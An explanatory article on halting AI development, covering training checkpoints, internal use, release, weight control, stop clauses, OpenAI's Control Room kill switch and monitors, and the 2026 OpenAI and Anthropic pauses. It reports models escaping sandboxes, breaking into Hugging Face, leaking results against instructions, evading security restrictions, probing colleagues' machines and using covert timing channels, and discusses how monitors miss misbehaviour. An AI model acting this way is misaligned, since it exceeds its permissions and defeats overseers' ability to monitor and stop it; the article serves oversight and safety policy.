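# What halting AI development means in practice: training, internal use, release and weights

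## The stages of a model's life and the points where work can stop

Halting an AI model means stopping some part of the work on it, usually because the developer or someone else thinks that work has become too dangerous to continue. A company can stop training the model, stop its own staff and systems from using it, keep it from outsiders, or lock away or delete the files that make it up. OpenAI did the first three at different times in 2026, with different models. A halt is called a pause if the developer means to lift it, and an abort if it ends a training run for good.

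Company policies, laws and public appeals for a halt often refer to only one of these acts, or use a word like "deployment" that could cover two. To work out what such wording stops, readers need to know what a developer has on its machines at each stage of a model's life, and who or what is running the model.

### One model from first training to release

Suppose a company starts work on a new model, Heron. The company and the model are invented, but real developers work in this way.

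Heron begins as a neural network, a very large set of connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, represented by a number called a weight, and training consists of adjusting these weights. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the network receives an enormous quantity of text, images and other data, and software corrects the weights when its predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At intervals the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that engineers can resume training after a fault. A few weeks into training, the company therefore already has several checkpoints, each of which is a model that someone with enough computing power could run.

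Post-training turns this raw model into something useful. It includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which Heron attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results. Attempting a task requires inference, which means running the model to produce output. RL therefore already involves many running copies of Heron, often with tools that execute code, and things can go wrong before any employee has put the model to work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training exploited a badly configured network service and gained limited access to the internet.

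Developers go back and forth between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, and testers often work on checkpoints from a run that is still going. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends having checkpoints attack the sandboxes, the isolated computing environments meant to contain them. Outsiders may also get copies to examine. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, under agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026, four independent evaluators receive access to internal resources that can include checkpoints, and one of them, Apollo Research, will study some models never released to the public. By this point Heron exists in many versions, possibly including a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the usual safety training so that testers can measure its full abilities.

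Then the staff start to use the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes it more narrowly as employees using models for practical work, and places training and testing in an earlier "research" stage. Internal deployment can greatly expand a model's access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's employees can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

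Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, collected what companies have disclosed about how long they use models internally before release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced on 7 April. For GPT-5, the only figure is three weeks of outside testing before release, and the internal period may have been longer. Outsiders mostly learn such dates afterwards, if at all. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal deployment gives regulators none of the signals that a public launch does.

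External release makes Heron available outside the company, either to selected partners or to the general public. Usually customers reach the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off access. In an open-weight release, anyone may download the weights, and the company can never recall them. Training continues after release. Developers fine-tune models in service and make derivative models from them, for instance by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". While customers use Heron, the company is probably training Heron 2, and Heron is probably writing some of the code for it.

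OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. These reviews are natural points to stop work, but a developer can also stop in the middle of a stage or return a model to an earlier one.

### Four acts against four dangers

The four acts are stopping a model's training, restricting its use inside the company, withholding or withdrawing it from outsiders, and controlling its weights. Controlling the weights can mean securing them, by limiting who and what can access the files; freezing them, by keeping the files but letting nobody run or train them; or deleting the copies the company holds.

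People who call for a halt often cite four dangers. Someone may steal the weights. Customers may misuse the model, for example to plan a cyberattack. The model may do harm that nobody asked for. And the developer may use it to build a stronger model, which brings back the other three dangers in a more serious form.

| Act | Theft of the weights | Misuse by customers | Harmful action by the model itself | Use to build a stronger model |
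|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | Remains: checkpoints are still on disk | Remains for versions already released | Ends in the training run; remains wherever other copies run | This model gets no stronger, but existing copies can work on a successor |
| Restrict internal use | Falls somewhat, with fewer people and systems near the model | Remains | Ends in the restricted uses; remains in training and in customers' hands | Ends if the restriction covers research |
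| Withhold or withdraw release | Remains | Ends, except where outsiders hold the weights | Remains inside the company | Remains |
| Secure the weights | Falls | Remains | Remains, though the model has less chance to copy itself out | Remains |
| Freeze or delete the weights | Remains while frozen files exist; ends for deleted copies | Ends for copies under the developer's control | Ends for those copies | Ends for this model; derivatives remain |

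Withholding a dangerous model from release does not stop it from doing harm while its developer is running it. It sounds as if it would, which is why readers get the third row wrong most often. No decision about release could have prevented two incidents involving OpenAI's models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, together with a more capable unreleased model, had escaped an isolated environment during a test of cyber skills and broken into a database at another company, Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* stresses that the public had access to none of the models involved. The article also covers a case from the same week in which an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them on a public code site.

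OpenAI draws the same distinction. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026), about the model GPT-6 Astra, separates malicious use of the model from unauthorised actions by the model, and notes that the second danger exists during internal development as well as after release. After the code-site incident, the company accordingly paused internal access to the model, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) records, and later restored it with better safeguards.

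The risk of theft is harder to judge because the evidence is mostly argument. A thief with the weights can train away the safety measures and run the model where the developer cannot monitor it. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing an internally deployed model is probably no easier, and possibly harder, than stealing a released one whose weights the developer keeps. This counts against the idea that withholding a model makes theft more likely, but it does not address theft by insiders, who already have access. Delaney and colleagues also expect that a model far ahead of anything on the market would be a more attractive target. A company that withholds Heron and does nothing else still stores all the files a thief would want.

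The fourth danger can even grow when a company withholds a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the "privileged tasks" that internal models do: AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research and maintaining the infrastructure for this work. Transformer cites Anthropic's figure from June 2026 that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the company's internal code. A model that speeds up research this much is worth keeping from competitors, and both Stix and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues expect developers to release such models less readily for that reason. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has held back a release for safety or for competitive advantage, and in either case the company may be using the model to develop its successor.

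Stopping training keeps Heron from getting better and ends whatever Heron was doing inside the training run, but it doesn't stop versions already in use. If the company stops the run in June but had already given staff the May checkpoint, that checkpoint can go on writing code, and customers using an earlier version will notice no change. A ban on internal use would cover the May checkpoint but not the customers' version. Whether it would also cover tests depends on how the ban defines internal use, which matters because the Hugging Face attack took place during a test.

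### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Most existing promises to halt are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies linking levels of dangerous ability to the protections they will put in place. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted it that September. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* gave an early official description of the same scheme, in which developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each, and are prepared to pause development or deployment if the protections are missing.

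The levels are capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra duties apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. At High, OpenAI must store the weights securely and, depending on the field, have safeguards in place before release or large-scale internal use. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development. If the protections are ready, a model can cross a threshold without anything having to stop.

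Developers test a model to decide whether it has crossed a threshold, but the threshold descriptions leave room for judgement. In an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a more numerical measure for future thresholds, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations and would let progress continue past each threshold only after safeguards were shown to be sufficient.

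The number of safety frameworks that promise a halt depends on whether the halt applies to deployment or development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve frameworks and found that nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI had conditions for deployment alone, Magic and NVIDIA had them for development alone, and Cohere had neither. Eleven of the twelve covered the security of the weights. The count dates from December 2025, and companies have revised their frameworks since.

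### Seven questions for a stop clause

A stop clause is the sentence in a framework, law or proposal that specifies what must stop and when. This invented example, for Heron's developer, is close in style to real ones: "We will not deploy a model that reaches the Severe level until adequate safeguards are in place." Readers can use seven questions to check how much it actually settles.

1. What triggers it? Reaching the Severe level does, but somebody has to measure that. If the company tests only finished models, shortly before release, Heron could pass the level halfway through training and then spend months in staff use before anyone finds out.

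2. Which act does it stop? Everything hangs on "deploy". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its framework, used "deployment" for ways of releasing a technology for external impact, which leaves internal use out. Stix and colleagues examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could reach further than public or commercial release. Sometimes even a specialist reader cannot tell: *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found it unclear whether Amazon's use of the word includes internal deployment.

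3. Which models does it cover? "A model" could mean the finished Heron only. It could also take in the checkpoints, the helpful-only variant, a smaller model distilled from Heron, and Heron 2.

4. Who decides? Someone must rule that the level has been reached and that the safeguards fall short. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership takes the decision and a committee of the board oversees it, OpenAI's framework provides. A law might give the ruling to a regulator.

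5. What is exempt? The invented clause lists no exceptions, but some work nearly always continues, if only because engineers cannot check a safeguard without running the model behind it. When OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An exemption for "safety research" can be narrow or very wide, depending on who classifies the work.

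6. How long does it last? A clause can set a period, such as six months, or it can run until some condition holds. The word "until" makes this one open-ended, so it might last a weekend or for good.

7. What lifts it? "Adequate safeguards" is a standard that the company may not have written yet. If it writes the standard after the halt has begun, and then also judges whether it has met it, the clause leaves the company free to resume whenever it is satisfied with its own work.

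## Stopping a training run

A developer that wants to stop training can decline to start a run, pause a run that has begun, or abort it. If Heron's developer never starts pre-training Heron 2, the model doesn't exist, though the data, code and chips for it may be ready. If the company pauses the run halfway, it has a half-trained model, which engineers can continue training or use for something else. Aborting the run leaves the same half-trained model on disk unless someone deletes it, so management can still decide to resume training later.

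Developers routinely stop training runs because chips fail, the data contains errors, or early results don't justify the cost of continuing. They did this long before anyone asked them to stop runs for safety. It is harder to decide which runs to stop and what has to change before they continue.

A company's wording can leave it unclear whether it interrupted a training run or put off starting one. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI described its "largest planned frontier RL run" as on hold, which suggests the run had not begun. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had restarted a large run it had "previously paused". If the run had begun, OpenAI had a partly trained new version on its disks throughout the hold. Otherwise, the only model involved was the one the run would have started from.

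### What a checkpoint stores

A paused run loses little because a checkpoint stores both the model's weights and the records used to update them. At each step of training, software calculates a correction to every weight that would improve the results, and a program called the optimiser sets how far each weight moves. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent corrections and one of their squares. It moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second, so a weight moves faster the more consistently its corrections point the same way.

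The optimiser's averages take many steps to build up. Engineers could restart from the weights alone, but the optimiser's first updates would be poor until the averages had recovered. A checkpoint for resuming a run therefore includes the averages, along with the number of steps completed, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator.

The sizes are easy to work out. In a common recipe known as mixed precision, the chips do most of their arithmetic with two-byte numbers, while a four-byte copy of each weight accumulates changes so small that two bytes would round them away. For a model with one trillion weights, this gives:

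| Stored for each weight | Bytes | Total for one trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weight | 2 | 2 TB |
| High-precision copy of the weight | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of recent corrections | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of their squares | 4 | 4 TB |
| Everything | 14 | 14 TB |

The full checkpoint is seven times the size of the working weights. Engineers can reduce the total to 12 TB by leaving out the working copy, since rounding the high-precision copy reproduces it. Some developers save more space by storing the averages in fewer bytes. The chips also hold the latest corrections in memory, but the software recalculates those at every step, so they don't need to be saved. A single large hard drive could hold everything needed to resume the run. Someone who only wanted to run the model would need just the 2 TB of working weights.

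Suppose the software saves a checkpoint every hour during a 60-day run. A sudden stop then loses at most one hour of work out of 1,440, or about 0.07% of the run. A planned stop loses almost nothing, because engineers can save a last copy before they shut the job down. To resume, they load the files and check that the model's error rate matches what it was before the stop. The files stay the same however long the pause lasts, though after a year the company might prefer to start again with better methods.

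### Stopping RL by refusing inference

Pre-training works on data that already exists. The model ordinarily has no tools at this stage, and nobody acts on its predictions.

In RL, the training data consists of attempts at tasks made by running copies of the model. The optimiser changes the weights to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely, and the copies begin the next round with the new weights. If the machines that run these copies stop producing output, no new attempts arrive, and learning ends once the optimiser has used the attempts it already has. This also cuts off whatever the copies were doing with their tools, which in an emergency matters more than stopping the learning.

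OpenAI built a system on this principle, called Control Room, and presented it in November 2026. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, every research job has its own identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before generating output. Once someone stops a job, Control Room denies all further requests under that number. The stop does not depend on the job's own code obeying a shutdown command, so a model would gain nothing by altering the code to ignore one.

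A job can keep running for up to 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order to stop it, because the system handles a large number of requests and reuses recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that if Control Room breaks down or an attacker interferes with it, all requests to the models fail until it is working again. At the time of the report, this rule applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The rule means that one faulty service can halt a great deal of harmless work, but if requests went through during a failure, crashing Control Room would be a way to escape it. OpenAI also searches continually for models running outside the system, because Control Room can only refuse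 requests that reach it.

The 35 seconds begin when the order arrives, after somebody or something has noticed the problem. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not confirm a false alarm within a further 30 minutes. Under those rules, an hour could pass before anyone gave the order. The later system can be faster because, according to The Insider, a second model watches each frontier training run and can send the stop order to Control Room itself.

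The September incident, in which a model in training got onto the internet and reached an outside chatbot, showed why a switch outside the training job was useful. The monitor raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected. According to NDTV, this left staff unsure whether to stop it, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. A faster switch would have shortened the shutdown itself but would not have resolved their doubt about whether to use it.

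To stop pre-training, engineers have to shut down the training job. Refusing inference would not by itself stop it, because pre-training can continue without generating any output.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face attack in July by pausing inference for frontier models on its research computers, in any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It restored a more restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

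OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and announced the pause on 18 August. Neither that announcement nor the 1 September update gives the start and end dates. The pause covered some of the training for Astra, which had played no part in the attack. Fortune (2026) quoted a company spokesperson as saying "everything was paused after Hugging Face". But OpenAI's own posts describe a pause only to certain frontier training, and they do not mention a halt to pre-training.

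OpenAI imposed a second set of restrictions on 7 August, when it concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On 18 August a significant number of these workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI needed the smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards before it went ahead with the largest RL run.

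Before resuming, OpenAI isolated the computers on which models run code, so that a break-in at one service would not give access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI acknowledged that it had previously focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had not monitored every training or inference job that used tools. The new rules required monitoring for all RL training and tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

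The large RL run resumed on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. The episode therefore had no single end date, since the two-week pause and the hold on the large run ended at different times, and some restrictions on individual workloads were still in place when OpenAI reported on them.

### The stop from 20 September to 1 October

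OpenAI stopped again after the model in training reached the outside chatbot. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* dates the incident to 20 September. NDTV's agency report, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, dates it to 2 September, but the later date fits OpenAI's account better. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

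This time the stop covered training, evaluation and inference in which the most capable models used tools. It was broader than a pause in RL because it included tests and other internal work with finished models, but it left out less capable models and training without tools, such as ordinary pre-training.

During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems from the inside. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. In one experiment, described by The Hans India, agents in separate sandboxes exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory, without a network connection or shared file.

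OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed RL and internal inference. It reported that its testers had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. In late October, after the restart, NDTV reported that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that tests AI safety, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

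The work was also different when it resumed. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages to practise on. A model can still learn to search and read, but it cannot break into a live website unless it first gets out of the sandbox.

### Anthropic's paused environments and delayed pre-training

In mid-August, Anthropic did not expect to need a pause of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for one. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

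An RL environment is a setting in which a model practises, such as a simulated computer network with a task and a scoring program. Pausing some environments is a smaller step than pausing the whole run, because the model can keep training in the others. Doing so stops the model from practising the skills that the paused environments teach, which may be enough if the danger comes from those environments.

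Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions, and he thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The OpenAI stops of that summer and autumn support his concern about case-by-case decisions, since the company worked out much of what it would require for a restart after it had already stopped.

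Anthropic's later delay was planned. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for the next generation of models than it then had, and it mainly wanted time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment.

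Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. The commentary also objects that outsiders cannot check either the original date or the new one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. He defends a slower pace, and his position is consistent with Anthropic's decision not to start one training run while continuing most of its other work.

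Anthropic also used the time to work on safety and security. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from RL, pre-training and inference, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Separately, it adopted a trial rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

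According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes to the essay that smaller-scale research continued and would recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay past January if it is not satisfied by then with its progress on safety, a standard the company sets and judges for itself.

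### What a pause costs

Suppose Heron's developer has reserved 100,000 processors for a training run and pauses it for 14 days. The reserved time during the pause is 100,000 × 14 × 24, or 33.6 million processor-hours, which would cost about $67 million at an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour.

The company would lose that sum only if the processors stood idle. Normally it can use them for other jobs, such as smaller experiments, safety tests or serving customers. Its loss is then the value of the paused run minus the value of whatever replaced it. This is smaller, and outsiders can't easily estimate it. Pausing all tool-using work costs more than pausing one run because fewer jobs are left for the processors to run.

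The safeguards needed to restart a run can end up using more computing time than was lost in the pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the inference being monitored. If all 100,000 processors were doing monitored inference, the monitoring would need another 20,000. After 70 days, it would have used as much computing time as the run lost in the 14-day pause. A real RL run spends part of its computation on updating the weights, so its monitoring would take longer to reach that total.

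A developer that stops a training run also loses time against its competitors. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, argued that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost during the few months before rivals catch up. He was writing about delays to release, but a late training run can have the same effect. If Heron 2 would have led the market for four months but arrives six weeks late, while its rivals keep to their dates, it loses about a third of that period. Amodei similarly calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

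A spokesperson told Fortune that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. Anthropic's delay, by contrast, did not affect products already on sale or close to release. Tech Trenches notes that new versions of two Claude models, Fable and Mythos, came out on 9 November, two weeks after the prospectus disclosed the delay.

A delay of a given length also holds back more progress when progress is faster. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. If all such progress had stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would have lost as much progress as it made in twelve weeks a year earlier. But only one run was delayed, and the models that METR's researchers credited with much of the acceleration were already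 in use.

### Work that can replace the stopped run

A company that pauses a training run can use the freed processors to make its models more capable in other ways, most obviously through smaller runs. Researchers test changes to the data or the training method on small models, because full-sized trials would cost too much, and carry over the changes that work. Suppose that during a six-week delay they find a way to reach the same result with 10% less computation. A pre-training run that would have taken 100 days then takes 90, and the company has recovered 10 of the 42 days. Several such discoveries could recover most of the delay, although nobody can plan on making them.

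A company can also train an existing model further. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training some models and be moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. The transfer of staff out of the RL and pre-training teams is evidence against this, because those people would do the work. But the transfer doesn't show how Anthropic used its processors, and a company could do a good deal of post-training with the staff who remained.

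There is evidence that post-training can make up for a smaller training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing and AI progress, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable, which Epoch attributed to a shift of effort towards post-training. A ban on runs larger than GPT-4.5's would have allowed GPT-5. Epoch did not expect the pattern to last and thought that GPT-6 would probably need more computation again. The estimate therefore shows that post-training can deliver a large gain over months, but not that a company could do without larger runs for years.

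The same weakness affects the proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to set limits based partly on perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that perplexity describes the model at the end of pre-training and does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities by the time customers or staff use them.

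Pachocki had named this problem himself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the metric. For example, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z occurred, so its score would understate its ability. They would still welcome a limit on perplexity as one measure among several, and think it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

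Through distillation, a company that pauses the training of a large model can still use it to improve a smaller one. The large model's latest checkpoint can generate training examples for the smaller model or judge its answers during RL. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus but not released it. According to that report, Anthropic had used the model to generate training data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved significantly as a result. This second-hand account is weak evidence of what Anthropic did, but the method needs only a model that can produce output, so a ban on further training of the large model would not prevent it. A stop that also covered inference would.

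Finally, the company can get better results from the same weights by using more computation each time it runs the model. It can let the model work on a problem for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on 20% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, then the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. In practice the gain is smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the method helps much less when answers are hard to check. Code is often easy to check, so a company that has paused its training can use the freed processors to run more attempts at the code for its next model.

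## Restricting use inside the company

A company that has stopped training Heron can still use the latest checkpoint, and writing code for Heron 2 is an obvious use. To prevent that, the company has to limit which staff may run the model, on which computers, and for what purpose.

### What staff give an unreleased model

Customers usually reach a model through an interface that meters and logs their requests and allows only certain actions. Employees may face far fewer limits. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, an internal model can have permission to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems. Employees with the right permissions can also rewrite the model's standing instructions, so one person could make it cause harm, deliberately or through a badly worded prompt. The company may also give its staff the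 helpful-only version, because it trusts them more than anonymous customers and because an unrestricted model is more useful in research.

The harm a model can do therefore depends on its permissions as well as its abilities. If Heron misunderstands a request about clearing out old files, a customer in a chat window gets a bad answer, but an engineer who has connected Heron to the training cluster could lose a month of experiments.

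Models also do a growing share of the research. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. A capable model could quietly sabotage such work by altering figures, hiding awkward results or steering researchers towards dead ends. This is hypothetical, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that internal use can harm outsiders. Adler, the former OpenAI employee, compared such cases to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground.

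### Four degrees of restriction

A company can forbid internal use altogether or allow some of it under conditions. Four degrees cover most of the possibilities:

| Degree | What the company allows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No inference | The files stay in storage and nobody runs the model | Someone steals the files |
| Sandboxed testing only | Researchers run the model on isolated computers | The model escapes, or staff carry its ideas out and use them |
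| Limited monitored access | A chosen group uses the model for real work under close watch | The monitors miss something or react too late |
| Full internal deployment | Staff generally can use the model with the company's data and tools | The same failures, with many more users and connections |

A ban on all inference is the simplest rule to state and to check, but it would also end safety testing. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a stop system that connects every inference workload in research. OpenAI's engineers could use it to enforce much of the ban, though they would also have to close any access that employees have elsewhere.

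Sandboxed testing lets researchers study the model while limiting what it can access, but it doesn't limit what people do with the model's answers. If Heron works out a better training method inside a sandbox, a researcher can read the method and apply it to Heron 2 the same day.

Under limited, monitored access, the model does real tasks and the company relies on noticing trouble quickly. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's monitoring. Probes check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and AI agents can review the full session record to decide whether a human needs to step in. OpenAI uses this system to monitor its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations.

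OpenAI's account of 18 November 2026 has only three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Sandboxed testing falls under research, while limited access and full access both fall under internal deployment. A safety review is required before a model changes stage, so that requirement alone doesn't cover an expansion from fifty users to the whole staff. However, OpenAI also commits to assessing, at every stage, whether its protections are sufficient for the access a model has.

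The company relies on different protections as a model moves through the stages. During research it can't yet be confident of the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend, so it depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. Once employees connect the model to their messages and code, a sealed sandbox would block the access it needs, so the company has to rely more on alignment and live monitoring. IT之家 reports that OpenAI watches particularly for models that get round security restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations.

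### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI moved a model back down this scale in 2026. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in May that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff were using it under monitoring when it began to get round security restrictions to finish its tasks, in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused internal access. Its 20 July post about the episode gives no dates for the pause.

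OpenAI made four changes before it let staff use the model again. It turned the failures into new tests, so that future models would face the situations in which this one had gone wrong. It trained the model further, partly to remember instructions during long tasks, because its models had tended to lose track of them. It gave users a better view of what the model had done during a session. And it built a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved.

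This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is quick, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the job finished.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. An assessor who graded the attempt instead of the outcome might have rated that case as more severe.

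The replay was good evidence that the monitor could recognise kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about, but much weaker evidence about anything else. OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat the same actions, because its output varies from run to run and the reconstructions were imperfect. A replay without incident could therefore mean that the safeguards worked or that the model happened not to try anything. The post also gives no figures for the number of situations, the proportion of actions caught, or the false alarms.

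A small test would leave a lot of uncertainty even if every result were good. Suppose the replay had produced 30 serious attempts to get round a restriction and the monitor had caught them all. A monitor that misses 5% of such attempts would catch all 30 about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). With hundreds of staff running long sessions, a 5% miss rate would soon matter.

Business Today also reports that OpenAI later ran a cleaner test of detection by feeding the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Because the activity was recorded, chance did not affect the monitor's input. However, OpenAI had expanded the system after the attack, when its engineers already knew what it needed to catch.

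OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the July post and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious and interrupted people more than necessary. OpenAI later adjusted it to interrupt them less, so the current version differs somewhat from the one that went through the replay.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

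The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also delayed the "full internal deployment" of a frontier model. The word "full" suggests that some employees may have had access in the meantime. The report doesn't name the model or give the length of the delay, so outsiders can't tell how much work went ahead without it.

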